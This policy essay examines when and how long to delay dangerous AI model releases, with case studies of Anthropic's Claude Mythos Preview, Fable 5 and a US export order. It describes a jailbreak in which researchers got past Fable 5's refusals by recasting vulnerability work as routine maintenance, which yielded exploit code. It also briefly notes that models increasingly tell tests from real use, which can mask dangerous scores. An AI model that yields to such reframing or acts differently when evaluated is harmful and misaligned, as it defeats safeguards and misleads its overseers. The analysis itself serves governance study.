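# When to delay the release of dangerous AI models, for how long, and what should end the delay

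## What it means to delay a model, and what a rule must specify

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest that any developer has reached. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, each of which can write prose, answer chemistry questions and produce working code. In 2026, AI companies held back several frontier models, offered them only to approved users, or withdrew them after launch, mainly because the models had become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. No published rule specified which models to hold back, for how long, or what would end the delay, and companies and governments decided case by case.

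Delay here means keeping a finished model from some group of users for a time because wider use could cause severe harm. The abilities that could cause such harm are called dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control. It defines frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have such abilities, because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a given model has them. The paper concedes that this definition is too loose for a regulator to use. It suggests the amount of computation used to train a model as a first proxy, but notes that developers can also reach the frontier through better data and algorithms, which this measure misses.

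### One skill, two uses

Most of the 2026 cases involve software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider do something the program's makers never intended. Someone who finds a flaw can write an exploit, which is code that uses it to break in, or a patch that closes it. Attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way, so a model that searches well helps whoever has it. Biology has the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That help is as useful to someone growing a pathogen as it is to a vaccine laboratory.

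Even if attackers and defenders receive a better model on the same day, attackers benefit more because they have less to do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares the steps each side must take. Both have to find the flaw. The attacker then has to turn it into an exploit and strike, while the defender has to build a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, ship it, and wait for users to install it. Shipping the patch also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one. That work once took days or weeks and now takes hours.

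### The steps of release

A developer can stop at several points between finishing a model and giving it away. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four steps are enough to discuss delay: internal use by the developer's staff; trusted-partner access for selected organisations; general availability to any customer or member of the public through the developer's service; and open weights, where anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own machines.

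Up to and including general availability, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch how people use it, cut off an account, change the model for everybody at once, or switch it off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) (2026)* traces this idea to the researcher Toby Shevlane, who called it structured access. The developer loses these controls once it releases the weights openly. Hosting sites can take the weights down, which stops casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, no one can recall the copies already made.

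So the first three steps are reversible and open-weight release is not, with some qualifications. Revoking access does not erase an exploit that a user has already written. Partners can share passwords or screens, as Solaiman notes. The weights of a closed model can also leak. Those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer had planned a staged release, leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Even a model used only inside the company can be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

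Trusted-partner access also has a drawback. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics? (2026)* warns that keeping a model fully closed makes its defensive benefit narrow and dependent on one vendor's private choice of whom to admit. The paper presents OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as a middle course. This programme verifies the identity of people doing high-risk security work, and OpenAI has described it as growing to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

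If a dangerous model can be made generally available at tolerable risk, it is because of its safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing it. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts and check identities. They also run classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block or reroute the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, while a narrow one unlocks only a few. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made progress but that attackers still get through at a high rate. Safeguards are much weaker for models with open weights, because users can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run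 it without the classifiers.

Staged release predates these cyber models. Between February and November 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave OpenAI's first reasons. People could use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, so OpenAI published only a 124-million-parameter version and hoped to give the field time to discuss the matter. In May it added a 355-million version because it judged the risk of misuse substantially lower than for the full model and believed that many others could already train something similar. The 774-million version followed in August, after research with outside partners. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes one independent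 researcher who announced that he would publish his own copy. OpenAI released the full model in November, citing "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and a survey in which readers scored the model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 of the previous size. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's output, although the company had written in August that a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9%. The release may well have been right, but outsiders had no standard to check it against because the August plan named no result that would lead OpenAI to release or withhold the largest model.

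### Five things a rule must fix

Company policies have since become more detailed, but they still don't fill that gap. Landolt and colleagues read the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as determining whether to deploy a model, but not when or to whom. Solaiman also found no standard time frame for staged release, and observed that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

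A rule that did the job would have to fix a trigger threshold, a review clock, a clearance, a default at expiry, and who decides. An invented example shows why it needs all five. Suppose a country enacts the following:

> A developer may not release to the public any model that completes five or more of the ten break-ins in the national test set until the Testing Office clears it. The Office has 45 days to decide after it receives working access to the model, and may extend this once by 15 days if the developer alters the model during the review. The Office must clear the model if its testers, in 200 hours of work, find no universal jailbreak for cyber requests. If the Office does not decide by the deadline, the developer may release the model.

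A company called Northlight finishes a model called Heron, which completes six of the ten break-ins. Northlight knows that the law applies to Heron, when the delay must end at the latest, and what its engineers have to achieve in the meantime. The cases below remove the law's clauses one at a time.

Without the five-of-ten trigger threshold, the law would cover "dangerous" models with no test for which models are dangerous. The Office could then call in Heron and leave a rival's equally capable model alone, or Northlight could decide that Heron is not dangerous and never submit it.

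Without the 45-day review clock, the Office could hold Heron indefinitely without ever refusing its release. The law must also define a complete submission and list the grounds for an extension. Otherwise, the Office could keep the clock from starting by treating Northlight's submission as incomplete, or restart it by extending the review without giving a reason.

Suppose next that the law has no clearance test. After 200 hours, the testers have found one narrow jailbreak, which makes Heron explain a technique already in textbooks. One official would call that a pass and another would call it a failure, and both would be following the law.

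Without the last sentence, which sets the default at expiry, the law would leave it unclear whether Northlight could launch Heron on day 46. Northlight would believe it could, the Office would believe it could not, and the side with more to lose would give way. The law could instead have kept Heron blocked at that point. If the Office is overworked, that default would be safer but also harsher on Northlight. Either default is workable, but the parties need to know which one applies.

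Finally, suppose the law requires that a model "be cleared" but doesn't say by whom. If the testers find no universal jailbreak but the defence ministry still objects, Northlight could announce that it has read the test results and cleared Heron itself. Who should decide for real models is not settled. OpenAI made the decision for GPT-2, while *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators, rather than developers, run the tiers of access.

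Giving an official discretion to stop a release has some merit, because a developer may aim just below a published threshold. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous model might score four out of ten. An official with discretion could still stop it. A legislature can write this power into the rule as a separate trigger with stated grounds, so that a court or a competitor can see when the official has used it. The five clauses still require judgement, since someone has to choose the ten break-ins and hire good testers, but they confine it to decisions that other people can see.

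### Three reasons for waiting

The clearance clause is the hardest to write, because what should end a delay depends on what the delay is for. The 2026 cases mix three purposes: building safeguards, giving defenders time to fix what the model can attack, and letting a government examine the model. Delays for these purposes require different evidence to end and hold back different steps of release.

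A delay to build safeguards ends when red-teaming of the finished product shows that the safeguards work. The developer has everything it needs to build and test them. Trusted partners can use the model in the meantime, because the developer relies on knowing who they are rather than on safeguards. This reasoning does not apply to open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The developer would instead have to show that the model stays below the dangerous level even after hostile retraining, as Bengio and colleagues say OpenAI reported for its gpt-oss models in 2025.

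Repair happens outside the AI company, and it ends when the owners of important software have found the flaws that the model can find, fixed them, and persuaded users to install the fixes. Landolt and colleagues model this as a game in which the company first chooses who gets a new model and when, and an attacker and a defender then race over a set of flaws, round by round. Each side's chance of succeeding at a step on any attempt depends on which model it has. Once a patch ships, the share of machines it protects grows by a fixed fraction ρ per round, so full protection takes 1/ρ rounds (ten, if a tenth of users update each round) however quickly the defender wrote the patch. In the game, giving early access to the defender alone works best. Releasing to both sides at once gives the defender no lead, and withholding the model from everyone leaves both sides on the previous generation. The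 probabilities came from a panel of language models asked to act as forecasters, so they are weak evidence for any particular number of weeks. The game also implies that a delay for repair only makes sense if defenders have the model during it, and this conclusion is better supported because it follows from the defender having more to do than the attacker.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some field evidence from large US technology firms that received early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, they more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the share fell only as the number of disclosed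 flaws grew, while the number exploited did not change. Still, attackers do not seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures, which had been a concern. The study measures disclosure and fixing at a select group of firms, and does not show how far organisations such as small hospitals or water companies had got with installing the fixes.

*Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* proposes that anyone who says a restriction gains time should name the people it delays, list the substitutes those people could use, and state what protection defenders can deploy and when. A delay for repair fails that test if the attackers can already download something nearly as good. The test is harder to pass in biology, where the nearest equivalents of a patch are measures such as vaccine stockpiles and the screening of DNA orders, which cannot be deployed overnight.

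A government examination ends when the examiners have learned what they wanted to know, as shown by a completed set of tests. The safeguards may still be weak and the software unpatched at that point. Examination can also delay an earlier step than the other purposes do. US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for voluntary government access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model even to other trusted partners. If the examiners have no power to block the release, the delay ends when the time limit expires, whatever they find. If they do have that power, they need a ground for using it, which is likely to be bad safeguards or unpatched software.

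A developer can have more than one purpose in delaying a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 both to give the software industry time to prepare and because it had not yet built adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes statements that give both reasons. A rule has to specify what happens when one purpose has been met and another has not. Suppose that on day 30 Heron's classifiers stop every attack the testers try, but half the country's power companies have not installed their patches. The invented law would let Heron go on sale because it covers only jailbreaks, while a law written to protect the power companies would continue the delay.

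## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld until safeguards existed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access instead to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public.

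### The evidence for withholding it

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), sets out the technical grounds for withholding the model. The team put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. The team reported thousands of previously unknown flaws of high or critical severity. The oldest was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

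*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic was less concerned about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit already-patched flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the team ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, where the fifth step means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at step three and none higher. Mythos Preview reached step five on ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had working ones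 the next morning.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and outsiders could not inspect most of the flaws. Over 99% had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, a kind of fingerprint, of some of its findings. Once Anthropic releases a write-up, its hash can prove that the company had it in April, but not that the flaw it describes was serious. Outsiders could check a few claims immediately. Willison found the line that OpenBSD's developers had added three weeks earlier to fix the flaw there, and the surrounding code was about 27 years old. According to Anthropic, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model that could complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

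### A condition with no date and no pass mark

Anthropic said that it eventually wanted to release models of this class widely, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. That order was sensible, but Anthropic did not say when it expected to finish, how much the safeguards would have to block, or who besides Anthropic would judge them. It suggested that an independent body might one day run large security projects like Glasswing, but did not propose giving that body a say over releases.

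The condition for release also covered only safeguards, not repairs. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and what partners had fixed, but it never said how much fixing would be enough for release.

### Finding outran fixing

Anthropic first reported results on 22 May, day 45, in an update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic gave only totals and selected examples for its partners' software, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

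Anthropic published more about its own scans of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these 6,202 and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

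The numbers fall steeply because people still do most of the work after discovery. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, then has to design a patch. Maintainers were already flooded with poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Flaws of high or critical severity took two weeks on average to patch. Anthropic also pointed out that its usual 90-day period for fixing flaws before publication had not run out, and that maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it.

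Flaws were fixed faster when the organisation that found them also owned the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. They did this with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. This suggests that much of the backlog came from having to pass findings to someone else to fix.

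On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, many of them in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. The open-source figures since then show some progress. The table compares the figures for flaws of every severity at the time of the May update with those that Anthropic (2026) posted on its public dashboard on 2 November. Some of the May figures are from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, who copied them from the same dashboard.

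| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, the total reported grew by about 21 a day and the total patched by about three. Both totals are rough. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. It also lowered several totals in November after finding many duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). A flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a patch, whether or not anyone has installed it.

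The severity ratings also look less accurate the more people check them. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had confirmed only 62% of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) then compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's own maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. These comparisons measure slightly different things, but they are a reason to discount the 10,000 as well, unless the partners rated flaws more carefully than Claude did.

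Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its list of individual findings showed only 202. Anthropic did not update the list from 22 May until late August, a period that includes 6 July, when the promised 90-day report was due. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), a sceptical briefing for company boards, had advised readers to treat that date as a checkpoint. The May update covers part of what Anthropic had promised, but no separate report seems to have appeared by the deadline.

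### What Anthropic offered as proof

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers in Fable 5 that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model or speed up frontier AI development. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that because it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, they catch some harmless requests.

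Opus 4.8 can do some damage too. In Anthropic's own tests, reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash*, Opus 4.8 with its safeguards off could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws from a short description and produced a full working Firefox exploit in 8.8% of trials. With safeguards on, it reproduced 1% of the flaws. An attacker whom Fable 5 reroutes to Opus 4.8 must therefore still get past a second set of safeguards. The results also suggest that Anthropic kept to its April plan of trying cyber safeguards on an Opus model first.

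The main evidence that the new classifiers worked was that testers had not fully broken them. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that outside red-teaming organisations found none either. Quartz (2026), reporting on the US export order that shut off both models three days later, adds that, according to Anthropic, the testers included the US government and UK AISI. In the system card, Anthropic called its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. It also began storing all traffic on models of this class for 30 days as part of its safeguards work.

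CyberScoop noted that Anthropic did not specify whether testers had found partial jailbreaks in these tests. The total number of hours also means little without knowing who the testers were and how long each of them persisted. According to VKTR, Anthropic acknowledged that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is likely impossible, so finding none after 1,000 hours could only indicate how hard one was to find. In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. If testers did find narrow jailbreaks, there was no published standard for judging whether they were too many or too severe.

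### Which aim ended the delay

Anthropic ended the delay once it had safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because of "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic cannot have been waiting for the flaws to be repaired, because the last figures before the launch showed 6% of reported open-source flaws patched, and it had invited the 150 new organisations only a week earlier.

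The timing of the safeguards is a little odd. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed safeguards robust enough for general release. On 9 June, in a statement that appears in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, it said that it had been improving them for months and that they were now good enough. Both statements may be true. The classifiers could have existed on 2 June but still needed their final tests, and 25 people can do 1,000 hours of testing in a working week. But because Anthropic had set no pass mark, an outsider cannot tell whether the safeguards became good enough that week or Anthropic lowered its standard.

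There is a reasonable defence of releasing Fable 5 with so many flaws unpatched. Anthropic said it feared that other companies would soon release models like Mythos Preview without safeguards, and Fable 5 does not make defenders face such a model any sooner as long as its own safeguards hold. If they fail, the damage depends on how many flaws are still unpatched. The safeguards therefore needed to be stronger in June, when 6% of reported flaws had been patched, than if 60% had been. Anthropic did not say whether it had taken the backlog into account.

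### Access by tier

The model the public received on 9 June was better at almost everything, but it lacked the hacking ability that had caused the delay. Anthropic has since extended access to the cyber abilities in stages. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), dated 21 August, announced that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot prompt the model themselves and so cannot ask it for an exploit.

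A wider group got direct access on 6 October. Since April, Anthropic had run a program that loosened the safeguards on its weaker models for security professionals who proved their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the new version, which adds Mythos-class models and has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
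| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members move to the top tier, where Anthropic reviews new applicants together with the US government. The programme is much more explicit than the decision about Mythos Preview was, because applicants can read which certificates and test reports will help them and know roughly how long to wait. The waiting times are only targets, so an applicant whose review runs late has to keep waiting. Anthropic says Red Team reviews already take longer than two weeks. It also reserves the right to withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion"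 if it sees a breach of its policies.

Independent security researchers could not use this programme to work with a Mythos-class model under loosened safeguards until October. Their delay lasted about six months, so 63 days is a fair measure of the delay only for people who wanted the model for other purposes.

### Necessary, commercial or overstated

On the day Anthropic announced the restriction, Willison, a software developer, thought it was justified. He quoted two maintainers of software that much of the internet depends on. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from obviously wrong to real. Daniel Stenberg of the download tool curl said he was spending hours a day on them. Neither singled out Mythos Preview. Their testimony shows that maintainers were overloaded before its release, which makes a further wave of flaws more dangerous,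 but not that this model in particular needed holding back.

AppSec Santa (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders on 30 April, and quotes a headline about OpenAI's earlier criticism of Anthropic for limiting Mythos. OpenAI may have changed course because it came to see the same danger. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation, which is that selective access lets the companies sell a model while controlling it and gives them influence over which defenders get the best tools.

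Others doubted the danger itself. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. flyingpenguin describes a test that took two minutes and $0.75 to produce eight findings, two of which matched flaws Anthropic had showcased. Garrity recounts Stenberg's later experience with Mythos, which reported five vulnerabilities in curl, only one of which was confirmed.

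These are good reasons to distrust the counts of flaws. They are much weaker objections to withholding the model, because Anthropic based that decision largely on exploits. The company wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working Firefox exploits while its predecessor wrote two, and a cheap way of finding flaws does not explain that difference. The critics would have a much stronger case if someone had produced similar exploits with a cheaper model.

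Commercial motives explain the June release better than the decision to withhold the model in April. Nolan notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the launch, and that Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8. A company that cared only about revenue would have had reason to start selling in April, though the publicity from withholding the model was presumably worth something. Chris Boehm, a technology executive at the security firm Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that the June release was partly a race to be first. He also thought it would help defenders, because a capability that only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle for the industry". That somewhat understates Glasswing's reach, since a patch from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects everyone who installs it. But many organisations also run their own software, which no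 Glasswing partner will ever scan, and Fable 5 sends their harder security questions to Opus 4.8.

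## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn by export order and reinstated

Fable 5 had been public for three days when, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. That night the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding and apologised to customers. The public got Fable 5 back 19 days after the order.

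| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | Open to the public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department sends its order | Off | Off |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of approved organisations | Off | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | Off until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access | Open to the public | Approved organisations, with talks on the remaining partners |

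*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved on 26 June.

### From a limit on foreigners to a worldwide shutdown

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

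Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied them broadly, requiring a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" until further notice, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

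Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as a user in Toronto, and Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It needed to know immediately which users were US citizens or permanent residents, but had no reliable way to check. Many business customers had also built the models into their own software, which sends requests automatically and may serve foreign employees. Because the order was already in force and Lutnick was threatening criminal and civil penalties, Anthropic blocked access for Americans as well.

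Officials probably intended the order to cut off Americans as well as foreigners. By several accounts, they had earlier asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down altogether. Export law gave them no direct way to stop Americans from using it, but restricting foreigners' access had the same effect because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

Even the limit on foreigners had a doubtful legal basis. Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

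Commerce might answer that foreigners could copy a model by training another one on its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein has a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone mount a cyberattack might qualify. But that would justify controlling the dangerous answers, and Lutnick had restricted the whole model. Rozenshtein thinks that to justify a blanket ban, the government would also have to claim that Anthropic's safeguards were not stopping such answers.

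Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### What the Amazon report showed

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon took the finding to senior officials on 11 June, according to the press accounts collected in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. It is unclear from these accounts whether the government had asked Amazon for the finding.

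Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code containing flaws that were publicly known or that they had planted. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems, but it did much of the same work when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then took several steps by hand to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

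Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic called it a narrow jailbreak that had revealed minor flaws, all already known. It later tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5.

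Moussouris sided with Anthropic. She argued that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that helps them do this is working properly. She told *The Atlantic*, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But her opinion alone is weak grounds for considering the matter settled, because Anthropic chose her to review the report and she appears to be the only outside expert who had read it.

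About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls, but Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her had not read the report. Their letter is therefore poor evidence about the bypass, though it is good evidence that defenders valued these models. Kahn (2026), writing in *Fortune*, also quotes the signatories as saying that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does both better than any other model.

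Anthropic's comparison with other models is the strongest published evidence on either side. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, an attacker gained nothing by getting it from Fable 5. But the comparison only covers the flaws in the report, which were easy enough for weaker models to find. It cannot rule out that the same approach, tried on harder code, would have drawn out abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Testing this would require running the bypass against difficult targets and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5. Neither Anthropic's post nor the officials who claimed that the bypass gave access to all of the model's abilities reported such a test.

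Some of the government's other reasons rest entirely on anonymous sources. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Anthropic replied that nobody at the White House had raised this with it. Accounts of the hours before the order conflict. Administration officials told *The Wall Street Journal* that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to the company told FOX Business that officials gave no details in their first call and wanted Fable 5 taken down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

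A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence decision, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. No technical assessment supporting the order seems to have been made public.

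### Would the same standard halt every release?

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic disagreed that one narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that applying this standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

The claim is right if any narrow jailbreak is enough to require a model's withdrawal. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make perfect safeguards. Testers with enough time would find a narrow jailbreak in every new model, and all of them would have to be withdrawn.

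The government never stated its standard, though, and may have had a narrower one in mind, such as withdrawing a model only if a jailbreak threatened to expose Mythos-class hacking ability. In June that standard would have covered very few models, since by Anthropic's own account no rival was as capable, and developers could have kept releasing weaker ones. It would cover more models as other companies improved. Moussouris expected many systems to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months, including foreign and open-weight models that US export controls cannot reach. The standard might then hold back American models while comparable foreign ones stayed available.

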